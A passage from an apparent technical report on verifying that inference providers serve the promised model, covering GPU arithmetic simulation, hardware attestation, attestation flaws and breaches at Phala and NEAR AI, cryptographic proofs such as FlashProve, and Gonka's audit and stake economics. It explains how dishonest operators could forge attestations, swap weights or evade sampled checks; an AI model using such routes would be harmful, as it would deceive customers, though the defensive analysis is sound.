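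In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) leave the operator's GPU unchanged and have the referee simulate its arithmetic. They fed chosen numbers into Nvidia's matrix units and worked out how each generation rounds and adds. The A100's generation, for example, adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the H100's adds them all at once and keeps one more bit. A program following these rules on an ordinary processor matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

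A referee could use this method to check an operation exactly without slowing the operator down, as long as it knew which card the operator had used. So far the method covers only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues have not yet applied it to attention or whole models. Two honest operators with different cards would still get different results, so the network could compare their results only if their cards matched.

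### What one honest party costs

Needing only one honest checker, rather than an honest majority, is a large advantage in theory. If 40% of checkers are dishonest, a panel of 11 has a dishonest majority about 25% of the time, but all 11 are dishonest only 0.004% of the time.

However, the honest party needs the prompt and enough memory to run the promised model. It also has to run the task, lock up a deposit and respond to every round of the dispute on time. Dishonest challengers can delay the outcome by starting one false dispute after another, though they lose a stake each time.

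Few people will do all this for free, especially if they rarely find cheating, which is the verifier's dilemma again. A network could pay a second operator to repeat a random 1% of requests and use the search only when the answers differ. This would improve on Proof of Sampling, where a mismatch leads to a vote by every node. The repeated runs would add about 1% to computing costs, but operators would have to use reproducible software for every request because they wouldn't know which ones the network would check. With the measured overheads, the total increase would be about 100% with RepOps and 3% with EigenAI.

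The second operator must also be independent, because another machine belonging to the same attacker can return the same false answer.

Two providers who don't coordinate will still produce identical outputs if both save money by running the same 4-bit model file with the same reproducible software, so the referee will have no dispute to settle. To catch them, the network needs some checks by a party that gains nothing from using the cheaper model, such as a customer with its own GPU.

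## What attested hardware proves about the model

Attested hardware lets a customer check whether what a machine loaded matches a published record of what it should have loaded. This can expose a compressed copy of the model even if every operator serves the same one. The customer can make the check before sending a prompt, and nobody has to run the model twice.

This kind of attestation requires server hardware with two features that an ordinary gaming PC lacks. Intel's TDX, a feature of recent Xeon processors, runs a virtual machine whose memory the owner's other software cannot read. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the memory of H100 and H200 graphics cards, as Own Your Mind's *Targon* explains.

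An attestation identifies the promised model only if all of these are true:

1. A genuine chip signed it.
2. It covers all the software that handles the request, and someone has worked out what that software does.
3. That software checks the weights against a known hash when it loads them.
4. Nobody can change the settings later without the customer noticing.
5. The reply came from the machine that the attestation describes.

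Few services do all of this. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, tests attested services daily. In May 2026, only one of its 22 entries passed every automated check that applied to it, although several failed because the service timed out or no longer offered the model.

### A genuine chip

Each processor holds a secret key that its owner should not be able to read, and Intel issues a certificate that links the key to a genuine chip. A small Intel program, the quoting enclave, signs the attestations. The customer's software has to check that this program is Intel's.

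Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) describes a flaw in dcap-qvl, a software library that checks hardware attestations. The library downloaded a description of Intel's signing program but didn't verify the description's signature. A cheating operator could have forged the description so that the library accepted a signing program that wasn't Intel's. The operator could then have faked an attestation to the promised model from an ordinary computer while serving a different model. Version 0.3.9 fixed the flaw. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* reported a similar problem in a checking tool published by Phala, a company that runs models on attested machines. The tool read signed verdicts from Nvidia and Intel without verifying the signatures.

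A genuine chip may also run old firmware with known weaknesses. Cohere's *Verifying deployment* treats outdated firmware as a warning rather than a failure. That may be reasonable for a company's own servers, but in a market of strangers an operator could keep old firmware in order to exploit its weaknesses.

Operators have physical access to the hardware, and physical attacks have defeated the protections that attestation relies on. An attestation normally doesn't reveal where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Proof of Cloud, an effort to show that a machine belongs to a known cloud operator. Requiring this proof would make physical attacks harder but would also exclude people who keep a server at home.

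### Software that someone has examined

When the machine starts, the processor and the start-up software record hashes of what they load. According to Cohere, Intel machines store the hashes for the firmware, the operating system, and the inference software with its configuration in separate registers. The graphics card provides its own evidence that it is genuine and runs verified firmware, but this evidence doesn't show which model is in the card's memory.

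A hash is useful only if the customer knows which program it represents. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can build the program and compare hashes. If the code is secret, an unchanged hash shows only that the operator is still running the same unknown program.

Even public software with the right hash may let the operator log in. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* found that every model RedPill offered under Phala's name ran on a developer version of the operating system, which installed a login key supplied by the operator at startup. The attestation recorded this accurately, so a customer who only checked that the hash matched the published software would have noticed nothing wrong. With that key, the operator could have logged in as administrator and started a different model.

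*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examined the route that Venice uses to pass encrypted prompts to attested machines. The gateway, which receives the prompts first, built its code as it started instead of running a fixed program with a known hash. The attestation also didn't show whether someone had added an administrator's login key. It didn't cover the model-serving software or the weights either, so although customers had some evidence of privacy, they had no evidence that the promised model had answered.

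Miller knows of only one professional review of this software, a 2025 audit of dstack, the open-source framework behind Phala's and NEAR AI's services. Phala reports that the most serious finding in a dstack audit was a firmware setting that trusted the host's software, which attested hardware is meant to keep out. The developers have since changed the setting.

### Weights checked as they load

An attestation normally describes the machine as it was when it started. The model server reads the weights from disk later, so a machine with a valid attestation can still load the wrong weights.

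Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference on attested machines, described a solution called Modelwrap. The program downloads an exact version of a model, divides it into 4-kilobyte blocks, and builds a Merkle tree of their hashes, like the trees that operators use to commit to their work in refereed delegation. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but the root hash is 32 bytes.

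The root hash goes into the operating system's start-up settings, which the chip measures. Whenever the model server reads a block from disk, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the tree. If a single bit is wrong, the read fails. The attestation therefore shows that the machine can't load any other weights from that disk, even though the chip takes the measurement before the machine loads any.

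The hashes add about 0.8% to the model's size, since each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash. On a fast disk, the checks make the first load take about 80% longer. After that, the weights are in the graphics card's memory and the model runs at full speed.

Anyone can download the same version of an open-weight model, run Modelwrap and compare the root hashes. If the weights are secret, customers can check only that the provider keeps using the same ones.

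In Tinfoil's system, the hash is part of a measurement that the chip signs, so a cheating provider would have to defeat the chip or find a flaw in the measured software. In a Hacker News discussion titled *How an inference provider can prove they're not serving a quantized model*, one reader objected that a provider could send the correct hash and run something else. This would be true if the provider simply reported the hash without the chip's signature.

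Another commenter complained that all the checking seemed to happen on the provider's own machine. The disk check does happen there, but the customer's software verifies the signed measurement from outside. Tinfoil's post was mostly about the disk check, which probably explains the confusion.

As a third commenter noted, a hash of the weights file doesn't cover other changes, such as a compressed key-value cache. Model servers such as vLLM can store the cache in 8 bits, and can also convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits after reading the correct file. Attestation rules out these shortcuts only if it also covers the settings that control them. The commenter preferred to compare providers' benchmark scores because they also reflect changes like a compressed cache, but benchmarks are poor at detecting compression, as Cai and colleagues' tests of an 8-bit Llama model showed.

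A root hash identifies a particular file, but that file may be a 4-bit copy of the promised model, so the customer still has to compare the hash with the promised model's hash. Attestation also helps honest sellers of compressed models, because they can prove which copy they serve.

### Settings that stay fixed

A program that passes attestation can still misbehave if someone can change its behaviour through a setting that the measurement leaves out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how WhatsApp's system took its measurement before loading configuration files. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used one of those files to make the system load malicious code without changing the attestation. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

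In an inference market, an operator could use a gap like this to turn on 8-bit conversion, shorten the context or insert a hidden instruction. Tinfoil closes the gap by putting a hash of the configuration file in the start-up settings. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the machine checks the file against this hash before it opens the disk that holds the weights.

Settings can also change after a customer has approved a machine. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines in June. Phala says the script may have read secrets stored in the machines' settings, and doesn't mention any change to a model. An earlier approval doesn't cover such changes, so the customer's software has to check the machine again and refuse to connect if the measurement has changed.

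Checking the measurement is inconvenient because legitimate updates change it too. NEAR AI publishes new software hashes on a blockchain. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that hermes, a client program that can connect to NEAR AI, does not use a new version until someone has reviewed and approved its hash.

### A reply from the same machine

An operator could show customers the attestation of a protected machine but answer their requests on a cheaper one. To prevent this, the protected machine creates a key pair and includes the public key, or a hash of it, in its attestation. The private key never leaves the machine, so if the customer encrypts the prompt with the public key, the cheaper machine can't read it.

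The reply needs protection as well. Miller describes a weakness in Venice's system, where the key for encrypting the reply travels in the unencrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites that unencrypted part every time, so an insider could substitute their own key and read the replies. The same insider could probably replace a reply with another model's text and encrypt it for the customer, unless the protected machine had signed the original.

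Many services put a gateway in front of the machines that run the models, so customers need evidence about both. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that in May, NEAR AI's gateway checked that each model machine was genuinely protected, but its list of allowed software was empty, so any protected machine with up-to-date Intel firmware would have passed, whatever model it ran. The hermes client closed this gap for its own users by checking for the exact software expected with each model.

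The client also compared the model's name with the one the user had requested. On 5 May, this check caught a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 going to Qwen3.5-122B. The registry lists this as a silent substitution without giving a cause, and an automatic redirect from a withdrawn model would look the same. A customer who checked only that the hardware was genuine would have missed the switch.

A signed receipt can preserve this evidence for a later dispute. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format combining the model's identity, hashes of the prompt and reply, and data from the attestation. Phala's *Private Inference* says that every response already comes with a receipt, and its *Attestation report* tells customers to verify the gateway's attestation before trusting any receipt. The receipt should identify the model by the root hash of its weights, because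 a name copied from a settings file would be no better than the name providers already put in their replies.

### Two breaches in November 2026

The incidents at Phala and NEAR AI were breaches of security and confidentiality. Neither company is known to have served the wrong model as a result, but both incidents show how a system could appear valid without guaranteeing which model it runs.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name the three providers OpenRouter removed after Dragos's planted credentials leaked, but Miller says Phala was apparently one of them. The server involved was running in a developer bypass mode. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software in this mode. The attacker also got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware.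 Miller argues the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

Before the removal, OpenRouter was sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day. If a server bypasses the protection, its customers have no more evidence about the model than they would with an ordinary provider. Few people would notice a developer mode themselves, so customers' software has to reject such modes automatically.

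At NEAR AI, the flaw was in software that the attestation covered. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that serves its models, to run code on one inference server. On 8 November, the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and got into 18 AI agents that weren't running on protected hardware. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers.

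Miller traces the attack to a route that SGLang provides for updating a model's weights. The route could run code contained in incoming data, so it was supposed to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let the attacker reach an administrative route from outside. Teemoon, an app company, had reviewed every version of the software since July and warned in August that these routes had no password, but it missed the two flaws the attacker used.

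Someone who can run code inside the protected machine could replace the weights or edit the replies without changing the start-up measurement. Modelwrap wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it checks what the machine reads from disk, not what is already in memory. There is no evidence that the attacker at NEAR AI replaced weights or edited replies.

Such a flaw would be even more useful to a dishonest operator in a decentralized market. The attacker at NEAR AI had to find a way past the proxy, but an operator controls the network around its own machine and may be able to reach the unprotected route directly. The operator can also search the public source code for flaws and delay installing fixes. A compute network should therefore set a deadline for each security update and refuse attestations from older versions after that.

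### Targon on Bittensor

Targon, the Bittensor subnet that Manifold runs, uses attestation in a market of independent operators. Miners contribute servers with Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing, and validators score their performance. Customers' work runs inside protected machines under the Targon Virtual Machine, which handles attestation, exchanges encryption keys and schedules jobs. Targon aims to let buyers check the hardware before they send any data to a miner they don't know.

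Manifold and Intel described the design in a March 2026 paper. Own Your Mind quotes the paper's main argument: "Decentralization does not eliminate the trust problem, it redistributes it." Own Your Mind concludes that attestation reduces the problem to trusting Intel, but users must also trust Nvidia and Manifold. Manifold has published the code for the subnet's rewards but not the source code of the Targon Virtual Machine, so outsiders can't establish what the measured program does with the weights or whether it lets anyone change the model later.

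To know which model answered, buyers would need that source code and a hash of the model's weights in each attestation. Own Your Mind also asks for a live demonstration in which a buyer can verify a remote machine. All the customers it could identify were teams within the Bittensor ecosystem, so companies with strict security requirements may not yet have publicly tested the system.

Even when attestation doesn't prove which model is running, it can help a network like Targon avoid paying for hardware that doesn't exist. A fake GPU can't produce a valid Nvidia attestation. Each real card also has its own key, so the network can check whether the same card appears under two names.

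### Adding audits and deposits

A network that relies on attestation alone is exposed to any operator who bypasses it, because that operator can keep presenting valid evidence while cheating. Random re-execution provides a check that doesn't depend on the chip. If the operator serves a smaller model, its replies will still differ from the promised model's, and a checker can detect the difference with the fingerprints or token tests used on ordinary machines.

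Audits can make it unprofitable to break the protection just to save on computing. In the example where cheating saves $0.004 per request, suppose the network checks 1% of requests and a check exposes 80% of cheats. An operator who cheats every time will be exposed after 125 requests on average, having saved $0.50. If breaking the protection costs $100, the operator loses money even before the network takes its stake. Without audits, the operator would recover the $100 after 25,000 requests and could keep cheating for as long as the chip's evidence remained valid.

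Audits also find honest mistakes that attestation misses. If the approved software has a wrong prompt template or a cache bug, a machine running it will still produce a valid attestation. A checker running a separate, correctly configured copy of the model can detect the fault, but one running the same faulty software will get matching results and miss it.

Attestation makes audits more accurate. Attested operators can't easily claim a noisier card than they have, so the network can set a separate threshold for each combination of card and software. The network may be able to ban a chip as well as an account, so an expelled operator would need new hardware to return.

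Attestation also provides evidence on every request, not only on audited ones. This matters most for tampering and theft, which audits and deposits deter poorly. If the measured software behaves as its source code specifies and the encryption covers the whole route, an operator can't read a password in the prompt or change an account number in the reply.

But this protection fails completely if the operator breaks into the machine, and doing so pays much more than running a cheaper model saves. Redirecting a single $500 payment would cover the $100 in the example five times over, probably before any audit. Customers therefore still need a second operator to confirm payments, preferably one whose machine uses a different manufacturer's chip.

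Audits also weaken the privacy that attestation provides, because a checker needs the prompt to re-run a request. The network can require checkers to use attested machines too, as EigenAI does for its committees. That keeps the prompt encrypted outside protected hardware, but a flaw in that hardware or its software could affect both the operator and the checker.

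## Cryptographic proofs, sampled and complete

A cryptographic proof of inference lets customers check a reply on their own computers. It doesn't require an honest checker who can read the prompt and run the model, as audits do, or a chip that nobody has broken, as attestation does. The operator returns extra data with the reply, and the customer's computer checks that data against a commitment, a short digest that ties the operator to one exact set of weights. The customer needs no GPU or copy of the model. The operator does most of the extra computation, because it has to produce the proof.

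A complete proof covers every step of the computation, while a sampled proof covers a few random steps. Sampling takes far less computing work but leaves some chance that cheating goes unnoticed.

### A random path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues describe a sampled proof in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Several of them work at Offchain Labs, which develops the Arbitrum blockchain.

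They treat a model as layers of units. Each unit computes its value from the values in the layer before it:

a(j) = φ(Σ w(i,j) × a(i))

Here a(i) are the values feeding unit j, w(i,j) are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The protocol has five steps:

1. Someone publishes the root of a Merkle tree built from the promised model's weights.
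2. The operator runs the model, builds a second tree from all the internal values of that run, and sends its root with the output.
3. The customer replies with a random number, which selects one unit in the output layer.
4. The operator reveals that unit's value, the values feeding it and the weights between them, with Merkle proofs for each. The customer recomputes the unit's value.
5. The random number selects one of the feeding units, and the customer repeats the check there, layer by layer, back to the prompt.

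Suppose two values, 2 and 3, feed a unit through weights of 0.5 and 1, so the unit's value should be 4. An operator whose compressed copy of the model rounds the first weight to 0.4 would get 3.8, and the check would fail. Real checks need a small tolerance for numerical noise, but the noise can't build up along the path because the customer starts each check from the operator's values.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single units at random. They found that related models differ mainly in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes the later layers, and it connects the output to a prompt the customer already knows.

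They compared their protocol with zkLLM, an earlier system for complete proofs, on Llama 2 7B:

| | Sampled path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | About 6 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Size | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Time to check | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

The sampled proof is larger partly because it must include the weights along the path. The 6-millisecond figure covers internal values for what appears to be 64 tokens, so a long reply would take longer.

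### What a path can miss

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the protocol could distinguish similar models by comparing the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B. The internal values differed in every layer they sampled, by about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. They did not test a compressed copy of the same model. Their theory doesn't settle that case either, because it covers only substitutes whose outputs differ substantially from the promised model's.

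They also tried to forge the internal values. In one attack, they used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to search for values that would produce a chosen output. Across about 3.5 million paths on Llama 2 7B, the forged values were never closer than 0.373 to the real ones. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely tokens in the output and adjusted the internal values to match. Every attempt left a difference of at least 0.031.

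These results are encouraging, but they measure how far the forged values were from an honest run. The customer has no honest run to compare with and can check only whether each value follows from the values it was computed from. Forged values can be far from the honest ones and still pass that check on many paths, so the experiments don't give a detection rate.

In the worst case, an operator changes only one value in a layer of N units, and a random path finds it with probability 1/N, or 0.024% for 4,096 units. This attack saves no computation, because the operator still has to run the rest of the model, but it could be useful for tampering. By the deterrence condition, preventing an operator from redirecting a $500 payment this way would take a stake of about $2 million, even if the customer challenged every reply. Checking 100 paths would raise the detection rate to 2.4%, but the proof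 could grow to 340 MB.

The path check alone also misses laundering, so the customer has to check the chosen tokens against the model's scores as well.

The protocol therefore still needs a penalty, as Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* acknowledges while promoting the method. The penalty can be small if the operator only wants to save money. In the example where the fee is $0.010 and cheating saves $0.004, a stake of $0.03 per request is enough if customers challenge every reply and a path exposes a cheaper model just 10% of the time.

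### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for complete proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists secret substitution by a routing service among the problems it could solve.

A path can miss a false value because that value appears in only one place. Complete proofs of this kind avoid the problem by encoding the record of the computation so that an error in one value affects many encoded values. Suppose the record has 1,000 numbers. The operator finds the polynomial of degree 999 or less that passes through them and evaluates it at 4,000 positions. Two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than 999 positions, so changing a single number in the record changes at least 3,001 of the 4,000 results. The probability that fifty random checks all miss the change is below 10⁻³⁰. A real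 proof must also show that the numbers obey the model's equations, but it relies on the same principle to make detection nearly certain.

FlashProve is also a zero-knowledge system, so its proofs reveal nothing about the weights. That matters to companies with secret models, but much less in a market where anyone can download the weights. *Sable* (2026), a competing system for open-weight models, omits zero-knowledge from its main proof, but its proofs are still 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's.

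Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100, with 24 processor cores and 290 GB of ordinary memory, then proves about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests. A batch takes nearly four minutes, and a single request takes about one minute. Each proof is 18.8 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Before FlashProve, the only proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

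Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Song says this compares proving with processing existing text, and the speeds support that. At 72 times the proving speed, ordinary inference would handle about 8,000 tokens a second per card. In Patil's measurements, an H100 generated 9,271 tokens a second with a model that uses only 3 billion weights per token, so 8,000 is implausibly fast for generating text with 17 billion weights per token. If generating text takes three to five times as much GPU time as processing it, proving a generated reply takes about 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as producing it.

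It is less clear how much of a reply one proof covers. Razzaq describes a proof that the committed model produced the tokens of a request. But *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another verification method, describes the same one-minute measurement as proving a single new token after a 1,024-token prompt. If each proof covers only one new token, a 500-token reply would need 500 proofs.

The prototype also limits requests to 1,024 tokens, which rules out long documents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match. The protocol's security is proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but people still have to manually audit the software that produces the inference proofs. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate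 progress".

FlashProve's biggest limitation for a compute market is that it replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers and lookup tables. Song points out that ordinary serving software can diverge from this version on long texts or when two tokens are nearly tied. An honest operator then could not prove its own reply. To avoid this, operators would have to serve the whole-number version to every customer whose reply the network might select.

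### FlashProve-Next

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to remove this limitation. The operator runs its normal software, then commits to the internal values and proves only randomly selected blocks of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is incorrect, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ.

The operator derives the samples by hashing its own commitment, so a dishonest operator could keep changing the commitment until the samples miss the bad blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With 105 samples and half the blocks bad, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.

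By default, the system guarantees detection only when at least half of the work or half of the tokens are bad. Song gives these results and estimates for different cheats:

| Cheat | Computation saved | Share counted as bad | Reliably rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model for the whole reply | Varies with the model | About 100% | Yes |
| Fewer bits in every matrix multiplication | Varies with the format | 68%, or 100% including closely dependent steps | Yes |
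| Cheaper model for 49% of tokens | Less than half | 49% | No |
| Ignoring the least relevant earlier text | 12–15% at 4,000 tokens, 34–55% at 16,000–32,000 | Within the rounding allowance | No |
| Zeroing the earlier text's values after layer 6 of 80 | About 70% of the work on the prompt and cache | About 4% | No |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would catch more of these cheats, though not the last two, and would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Recording one more value per attention step reduces the saving from ignoring text to 6–8% at 4,000 tokens and 19–37% at the longer lengths. Nobody has measured how much the zeroing attack would damage the replies. Song considers it too exotic to defend against, which may be reasonable for a well-known company, but anonymous operators can read the published code and look for this kind of gap.

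The tests used small models. The savings from ignoring text were measured on a model with 4 billion weights, and the main proof ran on one with only 0.6 billion. The proof passed all 14 cheating tests but took 450 seconds of GPU time, far longer than FlashProve takes for one request to a much larger model. The rounding allowance looks sound so far, with no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks of honest work across five models.

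### Proving a share of replies

A network could select a random share of replies after the operators have signed them and demand a complete proof of each. If a proof costs m times as much as the reply and the network selects a share q, computing costs rise by a fraction q × m. For example, proving 1% of replies at 80 times the cost of a reply raises computing costs by 80%.

A complete proof has a detection rate of nearly 100%, so the deterrence condition gives the stake directly. For the request with a $0.010 fee and a $0.004 saving:

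| Share proved | Added cost at 80 times | Added cost at 20 times | Minimum stake per request at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800% | 200% | $0.03 |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | $0.39 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 2% | $3.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.2% | $39.99 |

Proving 1% of replies is too expensive for ordinary requests. If a request costs $0.008 to serve and a proof costs 80 times as much, each proof costs $0.64. Spread over 100 requests, that adds $0.0064 per request, which exceeds the operator's honest profit of $0.002. Having a checker re-run 1% of replies adds 0.2% to 0.33% to computing costs, and even with a detection rate of 80% it requires a stake of only $0.49.

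Proving 0.1% is more realistic, especially if the network withholds pay until the end of an epoch. An operator who serves at least 511 requests per epoch would then need no deposit. The figures don't include any slowdown from serving a version of the model that operators can prove.

Proofs make more sense where a re-run isn't good enough. A network could let operators use them to appeal against failed audits. If it audits 1% of replies, 1.4% of those audits are false alarms, and a proof takes 80 times as much computation as the reply, proving every wrongly flagged reply would add about 1.1% to the network's computation. FlashProve's speed makes such proofs plausible for short requests, although *VeriLLM* dismissed them as impractical for large models.

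A customer could also buy a proof before acting on a valuable reply. If the reply is a command to send $500, paying $0.64 and waiting a minute or two for a proof is reasonable. The proof must cover every token of the command and the rule for choosing those tokens. Asking a second operator costs only a cent, but the same attacker may own both operators.

### Whether these are the right weights

Like an attested hash, a proof ties a reply to particular weights, but the customer still has to know which model those weights belong to. Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone computed the commitment to the weights correctly after training. In an open-weight market, the network can create the commitment from the developer's published file and require every operator to use it.

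FlashProve's own test shows that a model's weights can easily differ from its label. According to *Sable*, the test used a third party's 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick. A customer who had paid for Meta's 16-bit version would receive a valid proof that the 4-bit copy had answered.

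## Combining the defences in a working network: Gonka and hybrid designs

Gonka is a live network that combines random audits, lost pay, deposits and a test of whether providers have the hardware they claim. Liberman's *Decentralized AI*, the network's whitepaper, set out the original design. Gonka's operators have since voted to change much of it, so the whitepaper, the current documentation and the live settings sometimes differ.

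### A daily contest for voting weight

Once a day, Gonka's operators compete in a timed contest called a Sprint, which lasts about ten minutes in Liberman's design. The result sets each operator's voting weight for the next epoch of about 24 hours. Voting weight determines how many votes an operator has, its share of newly issued coins and how much of other operators' work it must check.

In the whitepaper, an unpredictable random number generates a 2.3-billion-weight model that everyone must run. Each operator feeds it inputs derived from its own public key and looks for outputs close to a random target. About one input in 900 succeeds, so an operator who submits 1,000 successes has probably run the model about 900,000 times. Anyone can check those successes by running the model 1,000 times.

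The live contest uses the models that customers pay for, which rules out gaming PCs because the three current models are too large for them. Gonka lists GLM-5.3-Flash as needing 560 gigabytes of graphics memory. Random changes to the models' hidden layers stop operators from preparing results in advance, according to Gonka's *Glossary*.

The contest exposes operators who claim hardware they don't have, but it doesn't show which model answers customers. An operator could run the promised model during the contest and a compressed copy for the rest of the day. Surprise repeats of the contest make this harder, because the operator must have the promised model ready at short notice. An operator who scores half its original result or less in a repeat loses the epoch's reward.

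Gonka's *Validate ML Node Deployment* describes a tool that operators can use to test their machines beforehand. It recomputes results recorded on an honest machine and counts the mismatches. With the settings for GLM-5.3-Flash, the tool allows for up to 10% of results to differ and reports fraud if chance would produce at least that many mismatches less than 5% of the time. A machine would therefore fail with 28 or more mismatches out of 200.

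### Who answers and who checks

Gonka no longer relays requests through random operators. In May 2026 the network switched off three of its relay machines and sent all requests through a single gateway, according to Gonka's *Announcements* (2026). Approved brokers now run gateways, put payment in escrow and choose among the available operators. Customers therefore have to trust whoever routes their requests again, since a dishonest broker could choose machines it owns.

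In Liberman's design, each operator decides whether to check a reply by signing the request's ID with its private key and using the signature as a random number. Nobody else can predict the result, but everyone can verify it afterwards. An operator with 10% of the voting weight checks about one reply in 100, and all the operators together check about one in ten.

Gonka's *Rewards* describes a later version, in which each operator commits to a secret seed before the epoch and reveals it when claiming its reward. The blockchain then works out which replies the operator should have checked. An operator can complete overdue checks during the next epoch, but loses the reward if it can't account for them by the end of that epoch. In June, Gonka removed the seed-reveal round from the software behind the gateways, but its announcement didn't explain what replaced it.

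The seed shows only which replies operators had to check, not that they ran the model before approving them.

Each model has its own threshold for failing a check. The promised setup for GLM-5.3-Flash includes an 8-bit key-value cache, so an operator who uses one isn't cheating. Operators with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips may serve DeepSeek-V4-Flash from a third party's file that stores the weights in a different 4-bit format. Gonka says the precision is the same, but the checkers' threshold has to accept output from both files.

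In the whitepaper, when a reply fails a check, operators holding more than half of the voting weight must check it again. In a network of 100 operators with equal voting weight, each false alarm would therefore lead to 51 more checks. With an audit rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 1.4%, this would raise the total from 1 to about 1.7 checks per 100 requests.

If the network catches an operator cheating, the customer gets a refund. In Liberman's design, customers can also pay to report a suspicious reply. If the other operators confirm the report, they share the rewards the cheating operator loses with the customer.

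### What a cheating operator can lose

An operator with too many invalid replies is immediately removed from the active list and loses all its pay for the epoch and some of its deposit. Most of that pay may be newly issued coins. The network initially issued 323,000 of its own coin, GNK, per epoch, and the amount falls by about 0.05% each epoch. By epoch 395, in mid-September 2026, it was about 268,000, so an operator with 1% of the active voting weight would have received about 2,680 GNK. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, no exchange listed the coin in June, so its dollar value is uncertain.

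Operators don't have to make a deposit, but they earn less without one. Gonka's *Collateral* explains that 20% of an operator's voting weight counts unconditionally and the rest counts in proportion to the deposit:

active weight = 0.2W + 0.8W × (deposit / required deposit)

An operator who has earned a weight of 1,000 and pays half the required deposit has an active weight of 600. With no deposit, it has an active weight of 200 and receives a fifth as many new coins as it would with the full deposit. It can still serve customers, though, and if it cheats, the network has no deposit to take.

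The network can slash an operator's deposit for invalid work only once per epoch, and it destroys the slashed coins. The once-per-epoch limit matters little if the network removes the operator quickly, since a removed operator receives no more requests to cheat on.

Gonka releases new pay to operators gradually over 180 epochs. The penalties that Gonka lists cover only the current epoch's pay, so a penalized operator keeps the coins still due from earlier epochs, which could otherwise serve as a large deposit. BeeNet, by contrast, puts a week's earnings at risk.

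### One epoch of cheating

Since August 2026, Gonka has used new settings for the test that decides when to remove an operator. The test keeps a running score that rises with each invalid reply and falls with each valid one. It treats an 18% error rate as bad and removes the operator when the score reaches 40. Gonka doesn't state the acceptable error rate in its announcement, but all its examples fit a rate of 5%. With k failures in n checks, the score is then

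k × ln(0.18/0.05) + (n − k) × ln(0.82/0.95) ≈ 1.28k − 0.147(n − k)

The test can't remove an operator with fewer than 32 failures, since 31 in a row give a score of 39.7 and 32 give 41.0. Over a long period, it removes operators who fail more than about 10% of their checks.

This example applies the deterrence condition to the earlier $0.010 fee, $0.004 saving and 80% detection rate. The operator cheats on every request, has no deposit and receives no new coins. Other operators check exactly 1% of its replies, and only those replies count in the test.

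| Requests per epoch | Checks | Chance of removal | Expected loss of fees | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 0% | $0 | $12 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 44% | $18 | $16 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 99% | $49 | $20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | Nearly 100% | $100 | $40 |

Busy operators have good reason to be honest even without a deposit, and new coins increase what they could lose. But the test doesn't deter an operator with 3,000 requests, because it can't trigger a penalty at that volume. If operators had to deposit $100 and the network took 20% of it for invalid work, the expected loss from cheating would rise by about $9 at 4,000 requests but stay at zero at 3,000.

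More frequent checks would solve this. Liberman proposes checking every reply when there are 100 requests a day or fewer, with the audit rate falling to 1% at 10,000 or more. He describes the decrease as linear, which would give a rate of about 51% at 5,000 requests, but his example gives 5%. Even 5% would be enough to catch the operator with 3,000 requests. Gonka also runs a separate test at the end of each epoch, which may catch some subtler cheating.

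### Cheating within the tolerance

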